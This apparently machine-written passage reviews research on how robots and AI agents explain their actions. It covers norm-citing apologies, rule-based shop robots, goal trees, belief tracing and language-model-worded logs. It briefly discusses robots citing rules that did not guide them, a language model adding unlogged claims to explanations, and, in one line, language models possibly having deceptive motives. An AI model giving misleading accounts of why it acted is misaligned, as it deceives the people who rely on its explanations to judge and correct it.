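The answers about missing rules are guesses from how the robots behaved, since the news reports do not describe their programs.

All of the patrol robot's answers would have been too slow for Guebara, who needed to hear "I can't reach the police. Call 911." Arnold and colleagues stress timing for this reason. They suggest that the robot might have stated its role and tasks before anyone asked, and that it could have explained that only an authorised city official could redirect it. That explanation would have told her why it kept going, but it would not have helped her get the police. The people who put a machine marked "POLICE"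 in a park, with an emergency button that did not call the police, would have to justify that decision themselves, because no explanation from the robot could have done so.

In Pittsburgh, even the cause is in dispute. Arnold and colleagues write that the designers meant the robot to wait on the ramp for the light to change. A spokesman for its maker, Starship, told The Pitt News that the robots should wait behind the ramp, and blamed a mapping error at this junction. If Starship is right, the robot stopped in the wrong place because its map was wrong, and correcting the map would fix the problem. If the design was at fault, the same thing could happen at every ramp. Neither account explains why, according to Ackerman, the robot stayed where it was while other pedestrians crossed.

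Starship apologised, but changed its response after reviewing the robot's video. Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed* that Starship left the apology out of a new statement and said that Ackerman had travelled past the robot "without stopping". This detail is relevant to how much harm the robot did, but not to why it was standing there. Starship had gone from explaining the robot's position to defending it. According to Pittsburgh City Paper, Ackerman stood by her word "trapped" because the robot had forced her to change her path.

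### When talk of rules misleads

Suppose the delivery robot had told Ackerman, "I'm sorry if I've hurt you, I'm just trying to help." Arnold and colleagues use this sentence as an example of talk that is "crass and manipulative" unless the rule it appeals to really guides the system. The reason they give is that nothing otherwise connects the rule with how the system chooses its actions. To get from there to manipulation, the argument needs some further premises:

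1. When a robot cites a rule, the listener assumes that the rule influenced what it did.
2. She blames the robot less, or trusts it more, because of the rule.
3. If the rule does not guide the system, the robot would have acted in the same way without it.
4. So the robot has improved her opinion of it by giving her a false belief.

Malle's research on everyday explanation supports the first premise, since people take a stated reason to be one the agent acted on. The second premise is plausible but will not hold for every listener. "Manipulative" usually implies that somebody meant to influence the listener. The word fits a manufacturer that writes the apology to calm injured people, but it fits less well if a language model produces the same words because people often use them, so it is safer to call the sentence misleading.

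A designer could object that her intention is enough. People accept that a kettle switches itself off so that it won't boil dry, although the kettle has no representation of that danger. Similarly, engineers might limit the hospital robot's speed at night so that it doesn't wake patients, but store only the speed limit in the robot. When it says "I go slowly at night so that I don't wake anyone", it cites a purpose that did shape its behaviour, through the engineers.

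Arnold and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They ask whether a designer who describes a robot as "helping people cross the street" means that she trained it for that purpose or that the system itself has a representation of helping. A hospital robot can make clear that a purpose is its designers' by saying "My makers limit my speed at night so that I don't wake patients." A nurse who hears this will not expect the robot to slow down for a patient who is asleep in the afternoon.

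The Pittsburgh incident shows why the intention alone is not enough. By Starship's account, its designers meant the robots to keep ramps clear, but the map for that junction did not make them do so. If the robot had told Ackerman "I wait where I won't block anyone", it would have described what its makers wanted rather than what it was doing.

It is harder to say what counts as guiding the system. Arnold and colleagues favour rules that the robot stores explicitly, so that people can read and correct them. But a robot with a learned policy might reliably move off a ramp when a wheelchair approaches, without storing any such rule. Engineers could test this by sending people with and without wheelchairs towards the ramp. If the robot moves only for people in wheelchairs, it would be too strict to call the explanation "I keep ramps clear for wheelchair users" manipulative.

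### Learning rules by watching people

One way to give a robot social rules without writing them down is to let it learn from people's behaviour. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise a proposal of this kind by Stuart Russell and colleagues. Their proposal relies on inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes what others do and works out a reward that would make their behaviour a good choice.

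The people or machines it observes may behave badly. The 2017 paper describes a simulated shopper that can buy or steal a trinket. The trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, and the penalty for being caught stealing is 100. Leaving aside a small charge for time spent in the shop, the average results are:

- buying: 60 − 30 = 30
- stealing: 60 − (100 × the chance of being caught)

Stealing therefore has the higher expected value whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%. A system that learns from this shopper will learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for learning morality from observation in general.

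Even good behaviour does not show which rule someone is following. One person who sees a patient in pain may call a nurse, while another may hold the patient's hand, but both are following the rule that one should attend to someone in pain. People can also do the same thing for different reasons. A robot could watch porters take the long corridor whenever a cleaner is at work and learn to do the same, without learning whether they wanted to protect the cleaner or the clean floor. The paper lists four things that people consider when they judge an action and that a model of behaviour can miss: the agent's intentions, its reasons, the norms that apply, and what it would have done in other circumstances.

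Some rules also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot that comes from an isolation ward might have to turn left at a junction to be disinfected, while one that comes from the pharmacy must turn right. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation. If the situation is described only as "at the junction", no such reward can make left correct on one journey and right on the other. Engineers can add the robot's starting point to the description, but they can't learn from the method that this is the detail to add. If they add its whole history, the robot will never be in the same situation twice and will have trouble applying what it has learned.

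This technical objection applies less to newer systems that take in a long record of past events. The objection about reasons is harder to answer, because a language model can name a suitable rule without being guided by it.

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid, in which the robot learns by reward but chooses only among the actions that best satisfy a set of explicit rules. They illustrate it with a grid of nine squares and two possible destinations. A rule forbids the destination that is easier to reach, so the robot goes to the other. If asked why, it could truthfully answer that it must not enter the easier one. People would not have to write every rule by hand, because a system could also infer explicit rules from behaviour. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, by Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, tests this approach against inverse reinforcement learning. The same group later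 built a simulated shop robot that answers questions about its rules.

### Judging a decision by the beliefs behind it

Arnold and colleagues want explanations to match how the robot actually works. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified with much less. He has in mind neural networks that assess people for parole or loans, but the argument could extend to robots:

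1. These systems make decisions that human officials used to make.
2. People usually judge an official's decision by the beliefs and desires behind it, without an account of what happened in the official's brain.
3. Human brains are as hard to read as neural networks, or harder.
4. So, unless there is some special reason to ask for more, beliefs and desires should be enough for judging a machine's decision too.

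If a council bans tall buildings, for example, it records that it wanted to protect local recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. Residents can dispute those reasons without knowing what happened in the councillors' brains.

For Zerilli, an explanation that cites a system's beliefs must be short enough to understand, and it must let people predict the system's decisions in other cases much better than by chance. One of his examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" predicts the mistakes the network makes and is enough to show that the network's verdict was unjustified, even though it does not describe the network's calculations. An explanation must give someone who knows the subject enough information to assess the decision, whether or not it makes the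 decision look good.

This is convincing for the nurse, who can judge the detour from "it believed someone was mopping and wanted to avoid a collision" without seeing Q-values. The disagreement with Arnold and colleagues is over whether a description that predicts behaviour well is enough when it does not match the cause. They use the old philosophical example of a flagpole. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

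Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which a model predicts reoffending without using race, but does use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. That seems right for someone investigating whether the scores disadvantage one group. The explanation is much less helpful to a prisoner who wants his own score corrected, because the error may be in his criminal record.

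The same problem can arise with a robot. Suppose the hospital robot has learned to keep away from yellow cleaning carts. The explanation "It avoids cleaners" will predict its routes well as long as cleaners keep their carts beside them. A hospital that approved the robot based on this explanation would be wrong about its safety, and might not find out until a cleaner left her cart at the door and the robot failed to avoid her.

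Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for instance when a system malfunctions or when nobody knows how to interpret its reason. A medical system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover better than others. A doctor who is told only that the system believes this cannot tell whether to act on it. These patients probably recover better because hospitals treat them more aggressively, so treating them less would be a mistake.

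He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. This is reasonable for a network that scores loan applications, but the o3 experiment suggests that it is not safe for language models.

### What European law requires

People sometimes have a legal right to an explanation they can understand. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the firm had reached its result. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, reports that the Vienna Administrative Court listed the minimum information the customer should receive, including the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score.

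The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires the firm to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Merely giving the customer a formula or algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The hospital robot gives this kind of answer when it says "If nobody had been mopping, I would have taken the short corridor."

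A firm that regards some of the information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

The words "actually applied" bring the ruling closer to Arnold and colleagues' view than to Zerilli's, because an explanation that predicted the scores but described a different procedure would not meet that requirement. The customer must be able to understand the decision and then dispute whether it was justified, but the court did not require the firm to show that the decision was right.

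The ruling covers automated decisions about a person that use her personal data. It gives the nurse no right to an answer about the detour, because the robot used its map and sensors to choose a corridor and made no decision about her. Guebara and Ackerman were in the United States, but the ruling would probably not have helped them in Europe either, since neither robot appears to have used their personal data in a decision about them. The ruling might help a visitor whom a security robot turned away after checking her face against a list. It does not cover most of what robots do around people, such as choosing a route, waiting at a kerb or failing to stop.

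## Answers built from a robot's stored goals, beliefs and rules

The hospital robot can answer the nurse most directly if its designers store its goals, beliefs and rules as separate entries and have it use them both to act and to build its answers. MYCIN, the medical program of the 1970s, similarly answered WHY by reading up its tree of goals. Newer systems can also report preferences, rejected alternatives and where a belief came from.

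### Walking back through a tree of goals

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents usually keep their plans in a form that engineers can draw as a tree. The overall goal is at the top, and single actions are at the bottom. Some goals require every step below them. Others offer a choice of options, each with a condition that must hold before the agent can take it. The hospital robot's tree might look like this:

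- Deliver the medicine (do all of these in order)
  - Collect the medicine from the pharmacy
  - Reach the ward (choose one)
    - Take the short corridor, if nobody is in it
    - Take the long corridor, if it is open
    - Wait by the short corridor, if there is room to wait
  - Hand over the medicine

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, a 2022 summary of a longer paper from the year before, describe a program that answers "why did you do X?" from such a tree and a record of what the agent did. They use Malle's three kinds of reason: beliefs, desires and valuings. A valuing here is a preference for one option over another, which sounds more natural from a robot than "I like wide corridors". The program works roughly as follows:

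1. It checks the record. If the agent never did X, the question makes no sense.
2. It collects the conditions that had to hold for X and for the actions that led up to it. These are beliefs.
3. At each choice on the way to X, it adds the condition that made the chosen option available and the conditions that ruled out other options. These are beliefs too.
4. For each option that was available but not taken, it adds that the agent preferred the one it took. These are valuings.
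5. It adds the goals above X in the tree, which are desires. It skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted coffee from the shop" already tells the listener that the agent wanted coffee.
6. It adds any later action that X made possible, and any option that the agent tried first without success.

If the nurse asked why the robot took the long corridor, the robot would find that the long corridor was open, someone was in the short one, it ranked the detour above waiting, and its goal was to deliver the medicine.

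Winikoff and colleagues give the example of Jo, a visiting academic who wants coffee. A kitchen machine makes free but bad coffee and needs a staff card. Ann has a machine in her office that makes good, free coffee, but Jo can use it only if she is in. A shop sells very good coffee. When Ann is out and Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is that he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. If he first walked to Ann's office and found she had left, the explanation adds that he tried to get coffee there and failed.

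The program can also explain its choices in terms of quality, price and distance. It might report that it chose poorer coffee, even though quality was its top priority, because the coffee was cheaper and closer. The English is stiff (one answer includes "I desired to getShopCoffee"), but every part of an answer comes from an entry in the tree or the record.

In a first survey, 109 people each ranked five explanations of what the coffee-seeker did. The table gives the wording of each explanation when he goes to Ann's office, and shows whether it accounts for the two places he did not choose.

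| Explanation | Why not the kitchen? | Why not the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money" | Yes | Yes |
| "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop" | Yes | Yes |
| "This is the best possible coffee available" | Yes | No |
| "I've no money; Ann was in her room" | No | Yes |
| "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room" | No | No |

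People ranked the first two kinds above the other three. Winikoff and colleagues conclude that valuings make explanations better, since both of the favourites include one. But those two are also the only ones that deal with both alternatives, so people may have preferred them because they were more complete. In a second survey, about a software assistant, explanations with a valuing, a belief and a desire did best, and valuings again had the strongest link with people's preferences. People did not like statements of the form "I did this in order to be able to do that". Neither survey tested what people understood from the explanations.

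The last explanation in the table follows an older pattern proposed by Harbers. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, describes how her system searched a log of an agent's past states and actions for the beliefs and goals to mention. Stating the goal and the belief that made the action possible is simple, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose that action over others.

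### Leaving out what both options share

A full answer soon becomes too long for a busy ward. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an example in which an agent fetches its own staff card to use the kitchen coffee machine. The full answer to "why?" has six parts, including that Ann was absent and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's needs only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

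To shorten the answer, the program removes the goals and conditions that apply equally to both actions. The hospital robot would leave out the goal of delivering the medicine, because both corridors lead to the ward. The program also removes the conditions for earlier actions. Winikoff reasons from Grice's maxims that a person who asks about one action was not surprised by the ones before it. When the person does not name an alternative, the program finds every action that could have taken X's place and keeps whatever helps to explain why the robot chose X over at least one of them.

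Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to see how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones. Once the full answers had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer.

Winikoff then tested the answers on people, who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Some saw full explanations, some saw contrastive ones and some saw none. Among the 104 people in the analysis, contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Neither kind produced reliably more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. He suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated.

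The trust results need some caution because he excluded 27 people whose short and long answers about trust disagreed, and trust was one of the things he was measuring. But the study gives a clear example of how a contrastive answer can go wrong. A robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation compared this with tossing it, so the program left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Most readers preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never considered that the robot might toss the pancake.

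### A shop robot with two rules

Someone who prefers good coffee may settle for worse if the better shop is far enough away. People expect some rules to be firmer than that preference, and a robot that follows such rules should be able to explain which one determined its action. Arnold and colleagues show how this could work with a simulated shop robot.

The robot is shopping for its owner, who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It has enough money for either but not for both. It can pick things up, put them down, buy them and leave the shop, and nothing physically prevents it from leaving without paying. It has two rules, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The rule against shoplifting is:

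$$\forall x.\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(\mathit{holding}(x) \wedge \neg\mathit{bought}(x) \wedge \mathit{leftStore}\big)$$

In English, for every item $x$, it must never happen that the robot has left the store holding $x$ without having bought it. The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times from now on", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". The rule about getting the shopping is:

$$\forall x.\ \mathbf{F}\,\big(\mathit{holding}(x) \wedge \mathit{leftStore}\big)$$

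The symbol $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later time", so for every item, the robot should at some point have left the store holding it. The robot counts each item separately, so leaving one of the two items behind breaks this rule once.

The robot cannot fully obey both rules, so each has a priority. The rule against shoplifting has priority 1 and the rule about the shopping has priority 0. The robot should not break a higher-priority rule even once to avoid breaking a lower-priority rule any number of times. Arnold and colleagues compare this to a party guest, who should not kill someone to avoid forgetting that person's name. Rules with the same priority can be traded against each other, and their weights determine how much a breach of each one counts.

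| What the robot could do | Items taken without paying | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one item and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one item and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both items | 2 | 0 |

The robot compares the thefts first and considers the items left behind only to break a tie. It therefore buys one item, in this case the glasses, and leaves. If both rules had the same priority and a weight of 1, buying one item and stealing the other would count as one breach, the same as buying one and leaving the other behind, so the robot might do either.

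To plan its trip, the robot turns each rule into a small tracker of what has happened so far, such as whether it has paid for the glasses. This lets a rule depend on earlier events. The robot combines the trackers with a model of the shop and computes a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible.

### What the shop robot does with a "why"

The robot treats "why?" as a question about some property of its behaviour, such as "you bought the glasses" or "you did not buy everything". It then follows a procedure with three cases:

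1. If the property is false, the robot corrects the question. Asked why it didn't buy anything, it replies "I bought the glasses."
2. If the property could not have been otherwise, the robot says so. Asked why it didn't buy everything, it replies "It was impossible for me to buy everything."
3. If it could have behaved otherwise, the robot finds the best plan that lacks the property, meaning the one that breaks its rules least, and compares the breaches in that plan with its own.

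Suppose someone asks the robot why it did not leave the store holding everything. Unlike buying everything, this was possible, because the robot could have stolen what it couldn't afford. The third case applies, so the robot answers that it could have done so but would have broken more important rules.

If the person asks how it would have done that, the robot describes the plan it found: pick up the glasses and the watch, buy the watch, and leave. It doesn't describe stealing both items, because stealing one is enough to leave with both and breaks the rule fewer times. If asked what rules it would have broken, the robot says that it would have left the store with glasses it had not bought. If then asked how that would have been worse, it replies that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

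Each answer is short, and the person can stop asking as soon as she is satisfied. Together, the answers give the comparison that determined the robot's plan. The robot may not have considered this alternative in the shop, but it would have rejected it for the reason given.

The best alternative is sometimes just as good as what the robot did. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is asked why it bought the glasses. The robot answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and explains on request that it would have bought the watch. In effect, it admits that it had no particular reason for choosing the glasses, where a person might be tempted to invent one.

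The listener can also change the rules. If she says "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything", the robot works out its plan again. If she asks what rules it would follow, it mentions only the one against shoplifting. If she asks what it would have done, it says it would have left the store and broken no rules. It wouldn't have bought anything because it would have had no reason to shop. If she likes the result, she can say "Make it so", and the robot removes the rule permanently. A nurse could find out in the same way what the delivery robot would do if it didn't have to keep 80 centimetres away from people, without first testing the change near a cleaner.

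She can also add a rule directly by saying "You must not leave the store". In the published example, the robot receives this command after it has been shopping. When someone then asks which rules it broke, its answer includes leaving the store. The answer correctly compares the robot's behaviour with its current rules, but this rule did not exist when the robot left, so it could not have influenced what the robot did. A robot that lets people change its rules needs to record when each one took effect. It also needs to check who is speaking, or a thief could give it permission to leave without paying.

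### Turning logic into English

The shop robot's sentences read fairly naturally because a program rebuilds each formula as an English clause. It looks for a part of the formula that names an action, such as leaving, and makes that the main verb. It attaches other parts as phrases such as "while holding" or "which I have not bought". It drops "eventually", because people usually infer it, and adds "must" when the clause states a rule.

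The translation of the shopping rule is slightly too strong. The robot says that it must leave the store holding everything, when it actually tries to leave with as many items as possible. Kasenberg and colleagues chose the simpler wording on purpose, but a listener could reasonably ask how the robot can break something it "must" do.

They tested the answers on 89 people, who each read five written conversations with the robot. In one version, the robot gave the answers described above. In another, it gave only vague replies, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." In a third, it gave the same content as the full answers but in nearly raw logic, with phrases like "always not leave the store and holding thing".

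People who read the full version agreed more strongly that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted it more to obey norms than people who read the raw logic did (p = 0.004). The difference in trust between the full version and the vague one was not statistically significant (p = 0.060), so it is uncertain whether the details increased trust. The raw logic was also a weak baseline. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do with a different set of goods, which would have been a better test of whether they understood its decisions.

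The shop robot explains its rules well but explains the facts poorly. It says that buying everything was impossible, but not that it had too little money, because the procedure does not examine why something was impossible. A hospital robot built this way might tell the nurse that taking the short corridor would have broken a more important rule. If she asked which rule, it would say that it would have come too close to a person. She still would not know why the robot believed a person was there, and that belief is the part of the explanation most likely to be out of date.

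### Tracing a belief to an observation

*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that can explain where a belief came from. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, arranges objects on a table. It stores its knowledge as logical rules called axioms, such as "an object below another object cannot be picked up". It can withdraw a conclusion when new information contradicts it.

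To explain a belief, the robot looks for axioms that have the belief as their conclusion and whose conditions it also believes. It then explains those conditions in the same way, until no more axioms apply. The explanation usually ends with something the robot observed or did.

In one example, a green can stands on a white block, and a person asks why the robot did not pick up the white block at the start. One axiom is that the robot cannot pick up an object that is below another. The robot believed the white block was below the green can because it believed the can was on the block. No axiom explains this second belief, so the robot answers, "Because I observed the green can on the white block at step 0."

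The robot explains why it did something by searching its later actions. When asked why it picked up the green can, it looks for a later action that leaving the can in place would have prevented. It finds that it had to pick up the white block, which was under the can, and gives that as its reason.

For the nurse, "Because I observed someone in the short corridor at ten past two" would be much more useful than "Someone was mopping". She can tell that the robot did not get the information from the cleaning rota, and if it is now half past two, she knows that the information is old. Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* deals with the related case in which two parties disagree about what the agent believed, what its plans were or what happened around it. In their method, each side reveals its version a little at a time until they find where the versions differ.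 The nurse and the robot might find that they disagree only about whether the cleaner had left.

The robot can trace a belief only if it knows the axiom that produced it. In one example, it had put a white block on a green can, but when asked why it believed the block was there, it could not answer until it had learned that putting one object on another causes the first to be on the second. It learns such axioms when an action has an unexpected result. It simulates the action in different starting conditions, looks for what distinguishes the cases, and keeps a new axiom only if further examples support it.

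Mota and Sridharan asked the robot 400 questions about 100 plans for real scenes. They compared the facts in its answers with the facts a correct answer should contain, which they had prepared partly by hand. The table shows the share of these required facts that the robot mentioned.

| Question | Without learned axioms | With learned axioms |
|---|---|---|
| What was your plan? | 63% | 100% |
| Why did you do that? | 65% | 94% |
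| Why didn't you do something else? | 69% | 100% |
| Why did you believe that? | 96% | 100% |

Without the learned axioms, 55% of the robot's plans for these scenes were wrong, so part of the improvement probably came from having better plans to explain. Results for simulated scenes were similar. The study measured whether the answers contained the right facts but did not test whether people found the answers clear.

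"I observed" can also sound more certain than it should. The robot's vision system gives each observation a probability, and if that probability is high enough, the robot stores the observation as certain. The robot misrecognised how objects were positioned about 15% of the time. A robot that kept the probability could say "I probably saw someone there", and the nurse would know to check.

### Letting the listener choose how much to hear

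People differ in how much of the chain from action to goal they want explained. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* (2022) describes a system that lets them ask for more. It runs on the robot Pepper, which serves in this project as a companion for people at home. Because a companion has few fixed tasks, the researchers gave Pepper five needs: certainty, energy, social contact, relaxation and entertainment. Pepper also tracks the user's needs for contact and rest.

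Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that grows over time. The robot considers possible sequences of strategies, such as starting contact with someone or charging its battery, and estimates the level of each need $n_i$ afterwards. It chooses the sequence with the lowest score:

$$f = \sum_i w_i\, n_i^2$$

The weight $w_i$ is the importance of need $i$. Squaring makes one urgent need count for more than two moderate ones. With equal weights of 1, needs of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.82, while two needs of 0.5 score 0.50.

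The robot's explanations follow the same path from need to strategy to action. When it is driving up to someone, the templates would give answers like these:

| What the person wants to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| What it is doing | "I am approaching you." |
| More about what it is doing | "I am approaching you, because I wanted to establish contact with you." |
| Why it is doing it | "I wanted to establish contact with you." |
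| More about why | "I wanted to establish contact with you, because my need for social contact was high." |

The answer about social contact correctly gives the number that led to the choice, but it might make someone think the robot is lonely. The "need" is only a value that rises until the robot does something to lower it.

Eleven people completed a test in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Each spent about seven minutes with the robot and was told to find out what it was doing and why. They made 29 requests for an explanation, of which the robot recognised and answered 16 and failed to recognise 13. For nine of those 16, the robot had no current action or strategy, so it replied that it was doing nothing or had no goal. Only 7 of the 29 requests (24%) therefore got a substantive answer.

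People were most curious about the robot driving away from them. Many of the questions they asked while it was idle were about this movement, which it had just made. It was the only behaviour the designers had left out of the robot's record of itself. The part of the program that managed the conversation had triggered it directly, without going through needs and strategies, so the robot had no stored reason for it.

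Participants rated the explanations 5.27 out of 7 for being understandable, but only 4.0 for helping them understand why the robot behaved as it did. The researchers suggest that an idle robot should look back at its last action. The delivery robot would need to do this, since the nurse asks about the detour afterwards.

### Finding the cause in a log and rewording it

The explanations in *Self-Explaining Social Robots* use fixed sentences, which become monotonous for someone who hears them every day. Users of an earlier robot in a retirement home in Málaga had complained about this. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes a system that keeps the facts in a log and uses a language model to word the explanations.

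Whenever the robot changes what it is doing, it adds a row to the log with the time, the event and the conditions in its program that caused the event. For example, it might record that it offered José the menu because it had detected him, he had not yet ordered and it was not time for his therapy. Each cause links to the earlier row in which it occurred, so the robot could follow a chain of causes back in time, but the current version reports only the direct causes.

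The system answers a question in six steps:

1. It receives the question, such as "Why did my father Alberto choose his menu today?"
2. A trained classifier identifies the event in question and judges whether the speaker is a resident, a family member or a technician.
3. The system finds the most recent matching event in the log, together with its causes.
4. It looks up a plain description of each in a dictionary that people have written by hand.
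5. It joins the descriptions into a sentence with "because".
6. A small language model, Llama 3.1, shortens the sentence and adapts it to the speaker's role and question.

The explanation for Alberto's family was that the robot had finished his therapy session, saw that he had not eaten yet and offered him the menu. The explanation for a technician mentioned facial recognition.

Thirty people, mostly staff of a university electronics department, chose between four versions of each answer. The language model wrote one version from the logged causes alone and the others from the causes plus the question, the role or both. The version based on all three got the most votes in all 12 comparisons, with an average of 72%. The same people then made up 90 questions while imagining themselves in each role, and the classifier identified the role correctly for 76 (84%). In a third test, the answers were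 closest in meaning to human-written ones for the same role, but one of the researchers had written those.

The log is supposed to keep the explanations factually correct while the language model varies the wording, but the published answers show that this does not always work. In one case, the logged reason for the robot moving around a room was that it had finished a request and was looking for an opportunity to do something else. The answer for the family added that the robot might remind the father about his medication or help him find something. Neither suggestion was in the description that the language model received, yet 87% of participants chose this answer. Asking people which answer they prefer will not reveal such additions, and may even favor answers that contain them. The system would be safer if it compared the final answer with the logged causes before speaking.

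Guessing a person's role from how they word a question is also a weak basis for sharing personal information. Anyone who says "my father" may get the answer about Alberto's therapy meant for his family. The researchers suggest electronic badges and warn against discussing residents' health in common rooms.

### What the designers have to know and write

The shop robot knows exactly what each action will do and can see everything that matters. A hospital is less predictable. If the short corridor carries a 20% risk of a collision, the robot cannot compare the detour with one definite outcome, because the corridor would usually have been fine. Kasenberg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how a robot should explain a bad outcome caused by bad luck. A robot that assumes its information is complete will also repeat its mistakes with confidence, for instance when its map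 is out of date.

These systems also handle only certain sentences. According to *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), the shop robot can translate a statement between English and logic only if it contains exactly one "always" or "eventually", applied to conditions joined by "and". The logic includes "or", but a person could not give the robot the rule "wait by the lift or at the desk" in English. People must also phrase their questions in set ways, and someone who doesn't know those phrasings will often fail to get an answer. The retirement-home robot is more flexible about wording because its classifier learned from 20 sample questions for each event, but it can recognise only the 25 kinds of event in its training data.

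The shop robot has no model of what its listener knows, so it gives everyone the same answer. Follow-up questions partly make up for this, but the listener has to realise that something is missing before she can ask for it. Sorting people into residents, relatives and technicians is a coarse substitute for modelling what each person knows, because two relatives may know very different things about Alberto's day.

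Most of all, somebody has to write the entries. One published goal tree for a pancake-making robot uses 22 nodes, 14 of them actions, to cover a single household task. The retirement-home robot needs a description of every event that might appear in its log. Mota and Sridharan's robot can learn some of its axioms, which saves work, but its designers still chose the objects, properties and relations that could appear in those axioms. A hospital robot with no entry for "wet floor" could not learn to give that as its reason, even if it always avoided wet floors.

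## Answers for systems whose behaviour is learned or computed from numbers

Suppose the hospital replaces its delivery robot with one that learned to navigate by trial and error, using a neural network that converts camera images into wheel speeds. The new robot takes the same detour and the nurse asks the same question, but it has no goal tree to search for an answer.

A robot that plans with probabilities has a milder version of this problem. Its numbers have known meanings, such as a 20% risk of a collision, but they still have to be put into words. For both robots, something outside the controller must supply the wording.

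### Sentences with blanks for a planner's numbers

If each number in a system has a meaning, an engineer can write a sentence for it with a blank for its value. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, did this for a simulated robot that scouts buildings ahead of a human teammate. The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a model for machines that cannot see everything that matters to their decisions. It stores a probability for each thing it cannot see, updates the probabilities after every sensor reading, and takes the action with the highest average reward.

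For example, suppose the robot starts by giving a café a 50% chance of containing gunmen. Its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the camera detects nobody, the chance that gunmen are there falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.65} \approx 0.23$$

The robot can then report that it thinks the café is safe and is 77% confident. Each part of the planning model has its own template:

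| What the planner contains | Example from the paper |
|---|---|
| The action it chose | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| The probability behind the choice | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| The likely outcomes | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
| What its sensors reported | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| How reliable its sensors are | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
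| The rewards it expects | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

(NBC stands for nuclear, biological and chemical.) The sentence about protective gear is possible only because the designers split the reward into parts, one for the teammate's health and one for time.

Wang and colleagues tested some of these templates on 202 people, who each carried out three missions online. In each mission the robot scanned eight buildings, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear cost time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and restarted the mission. Half of the robots in the experiment were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, and people who worked with those robots had these average results:

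| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust (1 to 7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Its confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

The readings from the chemical detector and the camera were true but hardly helped, because a person who suspected the camera had nothing to check it against. The third sensor, a microphone, provided that check. If the camera showed no gunmen but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, she knew to put on the gear. When the robot was always right, none of the explanations made a reliable difference.

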